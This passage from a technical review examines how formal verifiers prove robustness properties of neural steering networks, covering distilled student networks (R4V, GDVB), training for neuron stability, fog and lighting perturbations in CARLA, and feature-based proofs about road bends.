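If a steering network is too large for a verifier, a developer can train a smaller "student" network to imitate the original "teacher" and verify the student instead. A developer can also change how the network is trained to make it easier to verify. Either way, the proof applies to the new network, so it is useful in practice only if that network drives well enough to replace the old one.

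### How R4V builds a student

Shriver and colleagues automated the student approach in a tool called R4V, short for "refactoring for verification". Refactoring code means reorganising it without changing what it does, but R4V only requires the student's outputs to be close to the teacher's on average.

The teacher network was an 82,669-neuron copy of DAVE-2, for which Neurify had returned only "unknown". Neurify also crashed on some runs, so its average of about 20,000 seconds per property comes from the best of up to five attempts.

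A developer tells R4V how to change the teacher's layers, using three operations:

- **Drop** removes whole layers. R4V then adjusts the next layer to fit its new input.
- **Scale** changes a layer's size by a chosen factor. In a convolutional layer it changes the number of grids, and in the input layer the height and width of the image.
- **Linearize** removes the shortcut from a residual block, leaving an ordinary sequence of layers. The ReLUs stay, so the block does not become linear.

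R4V trains the resulting network by distillation, which for a steering network means minimising the usual mean squared error against the teacher's outputs instead of the driver's recorded commands. Each DAVE-2 student went through the training images 50 times, and R4V kept the version with the lowest error on the validation images. Training took about 11 hours per student on average.

### Searching for a student that is small enough

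A student needs enough layers to imitate its teacher well, but few enough to be easier to verify than the teacher. Shriver and colleagues looked for students that had a mean squared error below 0.01 against the teacher and allowed a decision on every property within three hours. The properties were the ten with the 10-degree limit described earlier, and they let each pixel value change by up to 2.

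The table shows some of the students. The typical difference is the square root of the error, converted to degrees assuming the network outputs radians.

| Layers removed | Neurons | Error against teacher | Typical difference | Neurify's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the teacher) | 82,669 | 0 | 0° | 10 unknown, about 20,000 s each |
| Two largest fully connected | 81,405 | 0.003 | 3.1° | 10 proved, just under 3 hours each |
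| Last two convolutional | 77,933 | 0.005 | 4.1° | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 out of time |
| Last three convolutional | 74,045 | 0.008 | 5.1° | about 5,000 s each |
| Last four convolutional | 56,621 | 0.008 | 5.1° | 10 proved, under 3 hours each |
| All convolutional and the largest fully connected | 161 | 0.062 | 14.3° | about 30 s each |
| All but one small layer | 11 | 0.062 | 14.3° | 10 proved within seconds |

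The 161-neuron student is quick to verify but far too inaccurate. The 74,045-neuron student takes over 150 times as long to verify, but its error is within the limit. Its exact verification time is uncertain, because Shriver and colleagues also say it is 6.3 times faster to verify than the teacher, which would mean about 3,200 seconds per property. Three of the 16 students they tried met both requirements.

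Neuron count was a poor guide to how hard a network was to verify. Removing the two largest fully connected layers cut only 1.5 per cent of the neurons, yet Neurify ran 3.6 times faster and proved every property. Four properties remained undecided when two convolutional layers were removed instead, although this cut almost four times as many neurons. The fully connected layers probably matter more because they contain most of the network's weights and each of their units depends on every unit in the previous layer, so loose bounds spread quickly.

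The students with 11, 161 and 1,325 neurons all have the same error, 0.062, but little else in common. The 161-neuron student has about 3 million weights, more than the teacher, because its first layer connects to all 30,000 input values. A network that output the same command for every image would have an error equal to the variance of the teacher's commands, whatever its size. These three students may therefore have learned to output nearly a constant. If so, their proofs are close to worthless, like those for a network that always outputs "straight ahead". This risk is a good reason to set an error limit before counting proofs. Shriver and colleagues rejected the students with 11 and 161 neurons because of their error.

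### What four verifiers could decide

Shriver and colleagues also paired each of their two teachers with two verifiers. One of the four, Planet, is an early tool that combines a solver with a search over neuron signs.

| Verifier | Teacher | Result on the teacher | Result on the student | Time per property for the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | DAVE-2 | could not run | 10 of 10 proved | under a minute |
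| Neurify | DAVE-2 | 10 unknown | 10 of 10 proved | 41 minutes |
| ERAN | DroNet | could not run | 8 proved, 12 false, of 20 | about 10 minutes |
| Planet | DroNet | none decided in 24 hours | 1 proved, 2 false, of 20 | 19 minutes for the proof |

Reluplex's perfect score needs the most caution, because its student is the 1,325-neuron network with the suspicious error.

ERAN's 12 "false" results are also doubtful. Shriver and colleagues compared ERAN's computed bounds with the allowed range. If the bounds extend beyond that range, the result should be "unknown" unless someone finds an image that breaks the property. Some of the 12 properties may therefore be true.

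The DroNet student for ERAN kept only the final layer and one residual block without its shortcut. Its steering error against the teacher was 0.020, about as large as the teacher's own error of 0.021. The student for Planet differs more drastically from the original. It takes a grey image of 10 by 10 pixels instead of 200 by 200, so a proof about it has little to do with flying a drone. Even then, Planet failed to decide 17 properties. The two false results took an average of 12.6 hours each according to the results table, or 16.5 according to the text.

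### Families of students as test problems

Developers of verifiers can test their tools on student networks without checking how well those networks drive. *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues, 2020) presents GDVB, a program that generates a family of related problems from one "seed" network and property. The paper uses two seed networks, the 82,669-neuron DAVE-2 copy and a 48,074-neuron network that recognises handwritten digits.

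GDVB varies seven factors: the number of neurons, the number of convolutional layers, the number of fully connected layers, the size of the image, the range of its values, the radius of the pixel ball and the image at its centre. With five or six settings for each, there are 112,500 combinations, far too many to train. GDVB therefore uses a smaller set in which every allowed pair of settings occurs at least once.

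Suppose the numbers of neurons, convolutional layers and fully connected layers can each be 100 or 50 per cent of the seed network's. That gives eight combinations, but four are enough to include every pair of settings for any two factors: (100, 100, 100), (100, 50, 50), (50, 100, 50) and (50, 50, 100). For DAVE-2 with all seven factors, GDVB needed 44 problems. R4V built the networks, and the team trained each one five times from different starting weights.

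The table gives the average number of problems each verifier decided with a limit of four hours per problem. ERAN appears four times because it offers four ways of computing bounds.

| Verifier | DAVE-2 family (44) | Digit family (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 19.2 | 22.0 |
| ERAN, DeepPoly | 18.4 | 21.0 |
| ERAN, RefinePoly | 10.2 | 12.6 |
| ERAN, DeepZono | 7.2 | 11.4 |
| ERAN, RefineZono | 5.8 | 10.2 |
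| Reluplex | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Planet | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| BaB | 0 | 0.2 |
| BaB with smart branching | 0 | 0 |

Even the best tools decided fewer than half of the steering problems. Reluplex did better than Planet on the DAVE-2 family but worse on the digit family, so a researcher who tested only one family could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which tool is better. The "Refine" versions of ERAN decided fewer problems than the versions they build on, which Xu and colleagues attribute to networks with more layers.

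The starting weights mattered too. Across the five trainings, which used the same layers and properties, Neurify's total had a standard deviation of 2.6 problems. A developer who fails to verify a student may therefore succeed by retraining it from different starting weights.

Later papers used GDVB for tasks other than steering. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) used it to make 60 problems from a photograph classifier. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) used it to generate 608 digit-recognition problems and kept 90 that were hard enough.

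*Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) points out that generating benchmarks by retraining or distilling networks takes a lot of computation and often yields problems whose correct answer nobody knows. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* describes a way to construct problems with known answers. These exposed a programming error and several numerical tolerance issues in popular verifiers.

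### Training a network to be easier to verify

Shrinking a network is a crude way to make it verifiable, because verification time depends mostly on the number of unstable neurons, whose input can be positive for some images in the set and negative for others. The verifier never has to split stable neurons, and training can increase their share without removing any layers.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a term to the training objective that penalises unstable neurons. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's input, the term for that neuron is

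−tanh(1 + l · u).

The product l · u is negative when the bounds have different signs and positive when they have the same sign. For a neuron with bounds of −0.2 and 2.2, the term is about −0.51. If training moves the lower bound to 0.2, the term falls to about −0.89. Training minimises the objective, so it favours the stable neuron. Xiao and colleagues report that this made verification 4 to 13 times faster, in addition to the speedup from setting many weights to zero.

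In *Training for Verification*, Xu, Mozumder and colleagues compared 18 variants of this idea on three leading verifiers. One of their methods adjusts only a neuron's bias, the constant added to its weighted sum. Raising the bias by 0.2 would make the neuron in the example stable. Another method removes neurons that are already close to stable and lets the rest adapt. In the best cases, the verifiers solved five times as many problems and ran 14 times faster, with no loss of accuracy.

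Verification can fail even when many neurons are stable. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) tested another method of training for stability, this time on image classifiers. On one network, the method kept more than half the neurons stable under large pixel changes, while competing methods kept almost none stable. The verifier still could not confirm all the properties.

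A verifier can also exploit neuron stability without retraining the network, so its proofs apply to the original network. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* introduces VeriStable, a tool that checks after each split which other neurons have become stable as a result.

### An attempt with a robot car

Bukhari and colleagues tried to train a verifiable network for their robot car on its LEGO road. They wanted small pixel changes to have little effect on the network's estimate of the track's centre, and they built this requirement into the training objective:

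total loss = prediction error + λ · violation of the requirement.

To compute the second term, they used a differentiable logic, which turns a logical statement into a number that training can reduce. In the version they chose, for example, the truth value of "A and B" is the smaller of the truth values of A and B. During training, they searched for the pixel change that most violated the requirement, and a separate procedure kept adjusting the weight λ.

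In tests, the resulting network met the requirement much more often than a normally trained one. The team then tried to prove it for all small changes and failed with every tool:

- α,β-CROWN needed modification before it could handle a network that outputs coordinates instead of classes.
- Reluplex and BaB did not support some of the network's operations.
- nnenum stopped with an error.
- ERAN returned "unknown" after five seconds.
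- NNV returned bounds, but they were too wide to be useful.

NNV's bounds were far too loose for a useful proof. For one image, 112 pixels wide, each pixel could change by 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level if the scale runs from 0 to 1. The bounds put the horizontal position of the track's centre between pixels 9 and 107 for the normally trained network, and between 8 and 107 for the one with the extra requirement. When each pixel could change by 0.01, the bounds covered the whole image.

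Bukhari and colleagues take these bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but wide bounds can also come from the verifier's approximations. Finding two slightly altered images with very different outputs would confirm that the network is sensitive.

The network's max-pooling layers and tanh function limited the choice of tools more than its size did. Size was probably not the main obstacle, since the network has about 16,000 ReLU neurons, a fifth as many as Shriver's DAVE-2 copy. Training against the worst change found by a search makes violations rarer but doesn't necessarily tighten the network's bounds. Bukhari and colleagues conclude that creating verification-friendly networks for driving is still an open problem.

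### Why a proof about a student does not cover its teacher

In R4V, a proof about the student leaves the teacher unverified. An average error of 0.008 allows large differences on single images. If the network outputs radians, the two could differ by 30 degrees or more on up to 2.9 per cent of the images, because 0.008 divided by the square of 30 degrees in radians (0.274) is 0.029. In a validation set of about 10,000 images, the student might go straight while the teacher turns on nearly 300 of them. The real number is probably much smaller, but the average error alone doesn't rule out 300.

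The altered images in a pixel ball are a bigger problem, because the average does not include them at all. Student and teacher could agree on every recorded image and still react differently to a harmful pattern of small changes. To carry a proof over, one would need a limit γ on their difference for every image x in the ball:

|T(x) − y₀| ≤ |S(x) − y₀| + |T(x) − S(x)| ≤ δ + γ,

where S is the student, T the teacher, y₀ the driver's command and δ the limit proved for the student. But proving γ means verifying a combined network that contains the entire teacher, which was too large to verify in the first place.

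Counterexamples are more useful than proofs here because a developer can check them directly on the teacher. If a verifier finds an image that breaks the property on the student, running the teacher on the same image takes a fraction of a second. If the teacher fails too, the counterexample is valid for both networks. Otherwise, the teacher may still break the property on other images in the ball.

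### Putting the student in the car

The best reply to the objection is to discard the teacher and use the student for driving, as Shriver and colleagues intended with R4V. The proof then applies to the network that steers the car.

The student networks lose some accuracy. Shriver and colleagues' teacher network has a typical error of about 5.1 degrees against the human driver. If the students' deviations from the teacher are unrelated to the teacher's own errors, the typical error rises to about 6.0 degrees for the 81,405-neuron student and 7.2 degrees for the 74,045-neuron one. These are steering wheel angles, so the increase at the front wheels would be only a fraction of a degree. That may be acceptable, but Shriver and colleagues tested the students only on recorded images, which do not show how far a car would drift as small errors add up.

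Ghalan and colleagues retrained each student network on corrections from its own simulated drives until it stayed in its lane. They never verified the teacher networks, which have about 107,000 ReLU neurons each. The larger of the two arterial-road students was almost as large as its teacher.

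## Can a proof cover fog, night and low sun?

A proof can cover a simplified version of these conditions, in which a clear image gradually blends into a foggy, dark or shaded image of the same view. Ghalan and colleagues verified their four student networks on such blends. The results mostly match how the networks drove in simulation, but it is unclear how closely a half-blended image resembles half-strength fog.

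### A few numbers instead of thousands of free pixels

Pixel balls are unsuited to weather, so some researchers instead describe the disturbance by a formula with only a few adjustable numbers. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, did this for hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation. For brightness and contrast together, each pixel value x on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes

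min(max((1 + c) · x + b, 0), 1),

where b changes the brightness and c the contrast. The minimum and maximum keep the result between black and white. Two ReLUs can do the same job, because the expression equals ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) with z = (1 + c) · x + b. The formula can therefore become an extra layer in front of the network, and an ordinary verifier then has two inputs to deal with instead of thousands.

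Mohapatra and colleagues tested image classifiers, not steering networks. For one traffic-sign classifier, proofs that converted hue changes into pixel changes covered shifts of only about 5 degrees on the colour wheel on average, even with a separate limit for each pixel. The extra layer raised this to 46 degrees, and splitting the range of hues into smaller pieces raised it to 139. A search for counterexamples found misclassifications at 143 degrees on average, so the proofs came close to the true limit.

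Rotation was much harder. When a verifier based on linear bounds proves a property for a set of images in one pass, the proof also covers every mixture of those images. A mixture of two rotated copies looks like a double exposure, which may resemble a different sign. One pass can therefore cover only a tiny range of angles, averaging 0.04 degrees for the same classifier. Using half-degree intervals, each split into 100 pieces, raised the average to 31.5 degrees.

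Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, applied the idea to haze. They mixed each pixel with a fixed fog colour C:

altered pixel = (1 − h) · x + h · C,

where h runs from 0 (no haze) to 1 (nothing but fog colour). Using the verifier Marabou on two small speed-sign classifiers, they found the least haze that changed the answer for each of 30 images. Both classifiers could fail on one of these images after pixel changes of only 0.002, yet one classifier tolerated haze up to 0.45 and the other only up to 0.23. Robustness to pixel changes is evidently a poor guide to robustness in haze.

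For all 30 images, testing different amounts of haze gave the same threshold as the proof. With one adjustable number, careful testing usually comes close to the right threshold, but it cannot rule out a failure between two tested values.

### Checking steering networks image by image

Because stored images consist of whole numbers, Pei and colleagues could test a range of values without leaving gaps. There are infinitely many rotation angles between −2 and 2 degrees, but their program moves each pixel to the nearest whole position, so many angles produce the same image. A 100 by 100 pixel image has at most 8,370 different versions in this range. The program runs the network on each one, which amounts to a proof for the original image and doesn't require access to the network's weights.

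The table shows the average number of violations per image for Dave-orig, with the same limit of 0.1 on the change in the steering command as for shifted images.

| Change to the image | Range | Altered images (at most) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur (average over a square) | 2 to 10 pixels wide | 9 | 2.4 |
| Brightness | −100 to 100 grey levels | 200 | 35.6 |
| Contrast | factor of 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 11,294 |
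| Rotation | −2 to 2 degrees | 8,370 | 1,207 |

A 2-degree rotation corresponds to a slightly tilted camera. About one in seven of the tested rotations broke the limit. On Rambo, the slowest of the team's four steering networks, checking one image took 0.3 seconds for blur and about four minutes for rotation.

Pei and colleagues also simulated simple fog by laying a fog mask over the image and blurring the mask by different amounts. They found violations on Dave-orig, but the amount of blur has no clear relation to the density of real fog.

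Enumeration takes a lot of computation when disturbances combine. Nine blurs, 200 brightness levels and 400 small shifts give 720,000 images for a single frame. The number of images also depends on how the program rounds. A smoother method of rotation, which averages neighbouring pixels, would produce many more distinct images.

A moving camera adds another difficulty, because nearby parts of the scene shift more than distant parts. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) handles this kind of problem by moving each object in the image separately and bounding every resulting pixel. The paper demonstrates the method on three simple simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but not on driving.

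### Blending two renders of the same view

Ghalan and colleagues avoided writing a formula for fog. They took the paired CARLA images described earlier and verified the straight line between the clear image and the one in the bad condition:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

At s = 0 the image is clear, and at s = 1 it shows the full rendered condition. Paterson's haze is the special case where the second image is a single colour. Any mixture of two blends is also a blend, so the double-exposure problem that made rotation difficult does not occur.

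A network's worst error need not occur at full strength. Suppose a small network's steering command changes by

3 · ReLU(s) − 4 · ReLU(s − 0.4) degrees.

The first term shifts the command to one side as soon as the fog appears. The second shifts it back, but only once s exceeds 0.4. At full strength the change is 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 degrees, while at s = 0.4 it is 1.2 degrees. If the limit is 0.84 degrees, a test at full strength passes and misses the violation at s = 0.4.

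A verifier has to bound the change for every s. Interval arithmetic over the whole range gives an upper bound of 3 degrees for this network. Cutting the range into 16 equal pieces and bounding each one separately gives a largest upper bound of 1.35 degrees, close to the true maximum of 1.2.

Ghalan and colleagues also used 16 pieces, but with CROWN's tighter linear bounds. With only four pieces, one case came out at 1.07 times the limit. A more elaborate version of CROWN took far longer and improved the bounds very little. The shape of the network mattered more. With the same number of neurons, deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower ones, so the larger students have wider layers rather than more layers.

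### From lane width to a steering limit

To decide how much the steering command may change, Ghalan and colleagues started from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.500 metres wide and the simulated Tesla Model 3 is 2.164 metres wide, including its mirrors, so a centred car has (3.500 − 2.164)/2 = 0.668 metres of room on each side.

The earlier formula for sideways drift turns this room into a steering limit. A small constant error Δδ at the front wheels changes the car's heading at a rate of about v · Δδ / L, where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. After t seconds the heading is wrong by

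Δψ = v · Δδ · t / L.

A car with this heading error moves sideways at about v · Δψ. The sideways speed thus grows steadily with time, and adding it up over T seconds gives the distance

y = v² · T² · Δδ / (2L).

Setting y to 0.668 metres and T to 1.85 seconds and solving for Δδ gives

Δδ = 2 · 3.005 · 0.668 / (8.94² · 1.85²) ≈ 0.0147 radians, or 0.84 degrees.

This is 1.20% of the networks' 70-degree range. When the car reaches the edge of its lane, its heading is off by about 4.6 degrees, which is small enough for the approximations to hold.

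The same formula shows how long the car could tolerate the limits from other studies. The table again assumes a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and uses Ghalan's car and lane for every limit.

| Steering error | Error at the front wheels | Time to use up 0.668 m at 8.94 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghalan's limit | 0.84° | 1.85 s | 0.55 s |
| 10° at the front wheels | 10° | 0.54 s | 0.16 s |
| 10° at the steering wheel (Shriver) | 0.67° | 2.1 s | 0.62 s |
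| 30° at the steering wheel (Wang) | 2° | 1.2 s | 0.36 s |

A tolerance of 10 degrees can therefore mean about half a second or about two seconds, depending on which angle it refers to. Speed matters even more, because the permitted angle shrinks with the square of the speed. At 30 metres per second, Ghalan's limit would be 0.075 degrees at the front wheels, or about 1.1 degrees at the steering wheel. A proof that allows 10 degrees at the steering wheel would be far too loose for a motorway.

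The derivation assumes that nothing corrects the error for T seconds. In reality, a network receives new images as the car drifts and may steer back. T accounts for this feedback, and Ghalan and colleagues chose its value by observing how much steering bias the cars on the highway could tolerate before leaving the lane.

### An average over the route

A brief steering error that soon reverses hardly moves the car. When Ghalan and colleagues first tested the worst single image on each route, they rejected networks that drove well. They then switched to the average deviation over all P positions:

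D = (1/P) · Σ [N(xₚ(sₚ)) − N(xₚ(0))],

where xₚ(sₚ) is the image at position p with strength sₚ. The property holds if D stays between −0.0120 and 0.0120 for every choice of strengths, including choices that change from one position to the next. Computing the bound for one network in one condition takes a few minutes on a graphics processor.

The proof's advantage over testing is that it also covers all the strengths between the ones tested. Ghalan and colleagues point out that trying ten strengths at each of the arterial road's 133 positions would mean 10^133 combinations, but this overstates the advantage. Because the images are fixed in advance, the deviation at one position does not depend on the strength at another. The worst combination is therefore the worst strength at each position, and finding it among ten strengths takes only 1,330 runs of the network.

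A more serious drawback of averaging is that the average error can be within the limit even when the error at some positions is far above it. The limit comes from an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, in which the car travels about 17 metres. The positions are about 14 metres apart, so such an error affects only one or two of them, while the average covers all 133. If the command were wrong by 10 degrees at 11 positions and right everywhere else, the average error would be 0.83 degrees, which is still within the limit. Yet a 10-degree error would take the car out of its lane in about half a second.

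So even a successful proof does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. Averaging over a few neighbouring positions would fit the derivation better, but might also reject more networks that drive well.

### The sixteen verdicts

Each network drove three laps in each condition. The table shows the car's largest distance from the lane centre, out of the 67 centimetres available, and whether CROWN proved the limit on the average deviation.

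| Network | Clear | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear images | 28 cm, proved | 40 cm, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
| Highway, trained on all conditions | 12 cm, proved | 11 cm, proved | 26 cm, proved | 16 cm, proved |
| Arterial, trained on clear images | 42 cm, proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved | left lane, not proved |
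| Arterial, trained on all conditions | 40 cm, proved | 59 cm, not proved | 30 cm, not proved | 67 cm, proved |

The four proofs for clear conditions are vacuous because they compare each clear image with itself. In ten of the other twelve cases, including all six on the highway, the proof result matches the driving result. No network with a proof left its lane. Both mismatches involve the arterial network trained on all conditions, which drove well in fog and at night but did not get a proof for either.

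The agreement is encouraging but rests on little independent evidence. Four of the five meaningful proofs concern the highway, where Ghalan and colleagues had fitted the constant T to the driving results. The fifth is for the arterial in low sun, where the car used its entire lane budget, to within rounding.

On the arterial, the proof results also don't match the driving results. The network trained on all conditions drifted furthest in low sun, which has a proof, and least at night, which has none. One reason may be that the proof measures only how much the condition changes the steering command. The same network already strayed 40 centimetres from the centre in clear conditions, leaving a margin of only 27 centimetres. That would reduce the permitted steering error from 0.84 to about 0.34 degrees.

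Ghalan and colleagues report that the highway verdicts stay the same as T varies by a factor of 1.7. They make no such claim for the arterial, where several results are close to the limit.

The arterial was also harder for the networks themselves. Its tightest bends have a radius of 22 to 27 metres, compared with 45 to 63 on the highway. Ghalan and colleagues trained sixteen more students on all four conditions and drove 83 laps with a stricter pass mark, but none of the students passed. Even the large teacher network used 70 to 77 per cent of the lane budget in fog. After ruling out network size and image resolution, Ghalan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the road itself.

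### The worst strength can be in the middle

For two of the arterial cases without a proof, the average deviation is within the 0.84-degree limit at full strength but exceeds it at a lower strength. Both cases involve the network trained only on clear images. Deviations are given as multiples of this limit.

| Condition | Deviation at full strength | Worst single strength | Deviation at that strength |
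|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | s = 0.41 | 1.01 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | s = 0.60 | 1.87 |

Checking only the fully foggy and fully shaded images would therefore have passed both cases, which is the study's best argument for covering the whole range of strengths. On the highway, though, full strength was the worst single strength in all six cases.

Ghalan and colleagues use the intermediate strengths to explain why the network left its lane on every lap in these conditions. That explanation does not fit the experiment, because the car drove in the full rendered condition, where the average deviation was within the limit. The car may instead have left the lane because the network made large errors in a few places, which the average hides, or because the car drifted to positions from which the road looked different from the recorded images. The verdict "not proved" matched the driving result,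 but the two may have had different causes.

The fog result is also very close to the limit. If T were 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85, the deviation of 1.01 would no longer be a violation. The low-sun result would remain a violation even at T = 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for a surprised driver.

The two arterial cases where the network drove well lack a proof for a different reason, which is that the property is false. No single strength pushes the average beyond the limit, but Ghalan and colleagues found combinations that do, reaching 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. These are actual outputs of the network, so no sound verifier could have proved the property.

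It is debatable whether such combinations matter on a road. Fog can be patchy, and street lamps light some stretches more than others. But the worst combination requires the most harmful strength at every position, with each error pushing the car in the same direction. In the simulator, the condition has the same strength along the entire road. A less demanding property could limit how much the strength changes between neighbouring positions, but the verifier would then have to check the positions together.

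### How realistic is a blended image?

Fog hides distant objects more than nearby ones. In the standard physical model, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance, and doubling the fog's density has the same effect as doubling the distance. Suppose a distant lane marking keeps 2 per cent of its contrast in full fog. In fog half as dense, it would keep about 14 per cent. A half-strength blend, which averages the clear and foggy images, keeps 51 per cent. The network may therefore be tested on images with visible lane markings that real fog would hide.

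Night and low sun have similar problems. At night the simulator switches on the car's headlights, so a half-strength blend shows a half-lit daytime road with the headlights' glow at half brightness. In the low-sun blend, shadows darken in place instead of moving across the road as they do when the real sun sinks. Despite its name, the low-sun condition tests deep shade and not glare, because the simulated sun is low enough for the terrain to put the whole road in shadow. Ghalan and colleagues list glare as future work.

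Ghalan and colleagues first tried the physical fog model. It reproduced the simulator's fog reasonably well, accounting for about 85 per cent of the variation in the part of the image showing the road. But the network reacted far more strongly to the modelled fog than to the simulator's, so they abandoned the model. Models of night failed in the same way. Two images can look alike and still produce different steering commands, and the same can happen with a blend and a render at the same intermediate strength. Ghalan and colleagues report no comparison of the two.

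Another option is to replace a complicated formula with a trained network. *veriFIRE* (2026) does this for a wildfire detector. A small network learns to imitate the camera manufacturer's blur formula, which has four adjustable numbers, and the verifier treats this network and the detector as a single network. A similar network could imitate fog of varying density, but the proof would cover only the network's imitation of fog.

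Researchers can search for harmful fog without a formula that a verifier can handle. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) describes a way to add enough fog to a road image to change the steering command by at least a chosen amount. Such a search can show that a network fails, but it can't prove that the network is safe.

The study excludes rain because the simulator draws it with a random element that changes over time. Two images from the same position then differ in both where the drops are and how hard it is raining, and a single number cannot describe both.

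Ghalan and colleagues also did not drive at any of the intermediate strengths where they predict failures, leaving those tests to future work. CARLA can render thinner fog, so they could drive the arterial network through several densities and see whether it drifts further at some of them than in full fog. They would have to feed the network blended images while it drives to test the prediction at s = 0.41 itself, with the simulator rendering both versions of every view.

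## Can a proof refer to what is on the road?

A proof can refer to a bend or a red light, but so far only indirectly. In most of the published work, a trained network identifies which images show the bend, or generates the images that the proof covers, so the proof is only as reliable as that network.

### Why a left bend is not a set of pixel limits

One would like to prove that a steering network does not steer right when the road bends left. If positive outputs mean right turns, the output condition is N(x) ≤ 0. In practice, this condition needs some tolerance, because a car that has drifted towards the inside of a left bend may have to steer slightly right to recover. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their requirement in terms of strong bends and strong steering.

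The input condition is the obstacle, as it was for the strong right bend discussed earlier. Suppose two photographs show left bends, and the lane marking crosses pixel A in one and pixel B in the other. Any limits on individual pixels that admit both photographs must allow A and B each to be dark or bright, so they also admit an image in which both are dark and the marking has a gap. Including more photographs of left bends, with other curves and lighting, widens the limits until they admit nearly every image, including images of right bends.

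*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of a car that must slow down when a stop sign comes into view. Pixel constraints for this rule would have to capture the position and shape of every possible stop sign. Anyone who could write such constraints could use them to detect stop signs without machine learning.

### Recognising the bend inside the network

Cheng and colleagues used a second, small network in place of the missing input condition. They worked on a network from Audi that takes a camera image and outputs the next waypoint and orientation for the car to follow. The Audi network serves as a standby for a conventional system that detects objects and lane markings separately.

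The late layers of such a network contain a modest number of values, called features, that summarise what the network has extracted from the image. Cheng and colleagues trained a recogniser h to output 1 if the road bends strongly to the right and 0 otherwise, using the features from one late layer. People labelled the training images.

The verifier then works only on the recogniser and the layers after the chosen one. It tries to show that

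no feature vector v in S has both h(v) = 1 and an unsafe output g(v),

where g stands for the remaining layers and S for the set of feature vectors under consideration. Every image produces some feature vector. If the proof succeeds, the network is therefore safe on every image whose features lie in S and for which the recogniser outputs 1. The millions of neurons in the earlier layers drop out of the calculation.

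The difficulty is choosing S. If S contains every possible vector, the verifier finds unsafe ones that no image could produce. Bounds computed from the pixels through all the early layers would be sound, but usually far too loose. Cheng and colleagues instead recorded the features of the training images and used each neuron's smallest and largest values as its limits. If a neuron's output ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 on the training images, the proof assumes that it always stays in that range.

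These limits alone were often too loose as well, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. For example, suppose the layer has two neurons, a and b, and both stayed between 0 and 1 during training. The recogniser reports a right bend when a is at least 0.6, and the remaining layers compute a steering command of 20(b − 0.3) degrees, with right positive. The separate limits allow a = 0.6 and b = 0, which gives 6 degrees to the left in a right bend. If a and b never differed by more than 0.1 on the training images, b must be at least 0.5 whenever the recogniser reports a bend. The command is then at least 4 degrees to the right, so the property holds.

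The features of a new image may fall outside the recorded limits, so a monitor in the car has to check every camera image and raise a warning when they do. The check takes little computation, and Cheng and colleagues consider it worthwhile even without a proof, since unusual features may mean that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left the conditions it was designed for. They do not report how often the monitor would raise a warning.

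The training data came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. Using mixed-integer programming, the researchers proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight ahead in a right bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause. This stronger property matters more for driving, because a car that goes straight ahead in a bend also leaves its lane.

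The method did not work for every road condition. When Cheng and colleagues trained a recogniser for vehicles in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They attribute this to the network discarding information it does not need for its output, so that its late layers no longer show whether a vehicle is there. The method can therefore express only conditions about which those layers retain information.

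### What the recogniser's mistakes do to the proof

The argument so far assumes that the recogniser is always right. If it reports a bend where there is none, the proof covers some extra images, which can make the proof harder to complete but doesn't make it wrong. If it misses a real bend, the proof leaves out an image that it should cover.

Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such a miss γ and weaken their claim to a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ. The guarantee also requires the network to be safe on any training images of bends that the recogniser misses. If 5 per cent of all images show a strong right bend and the recogniser misses one in fifty of those, γ is 0.1 per cent and the guarantee holds with probability 99.9 per cent.

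That figure is misleadingly high because it counts every image without a bend as a success. A recogniser that never reported a bend would have a γ of 5 per cent and so a guarantee of 95 per cent, although the proof would cover no images. The share of bends missed is more informative, at 2 per cent for the first recogniser and 100 per cent for the one that never reports a bend.

The recogniser's misses are also likely to include images on which the network fails, because the recogniser uses the same features that the remaining layers use to choose the waypoint. If the early layers produce features resembling those of a left bend when the image shows a right bend in low sun, the network will probably steer left and the recogniser will probably report no right bend. The proof then excludes an image on which the network fails. A recogniser with its own camera input would be less likely to make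 the same error, but the verifier would have to handle pixels again.

The proof therefore covers the last layers of the network joined to a learned recogniser, and it holds only if the monitor raises no alarm. It is still one of the few results in which a verifier proved something about the shape of the road for a car manufacturer's network.

### Linking two outputs

A network with several outputs allows another kind of property, which needs no description of the image at all. DroNet, for example, outputs a steering angle and a collision probability. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, require that the drone not turn sharply when that probability is low:

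for every x in [0, 1]⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰: if P(x) ≤ 0.1, then −5° ≤ A(x) ≤ 5°,

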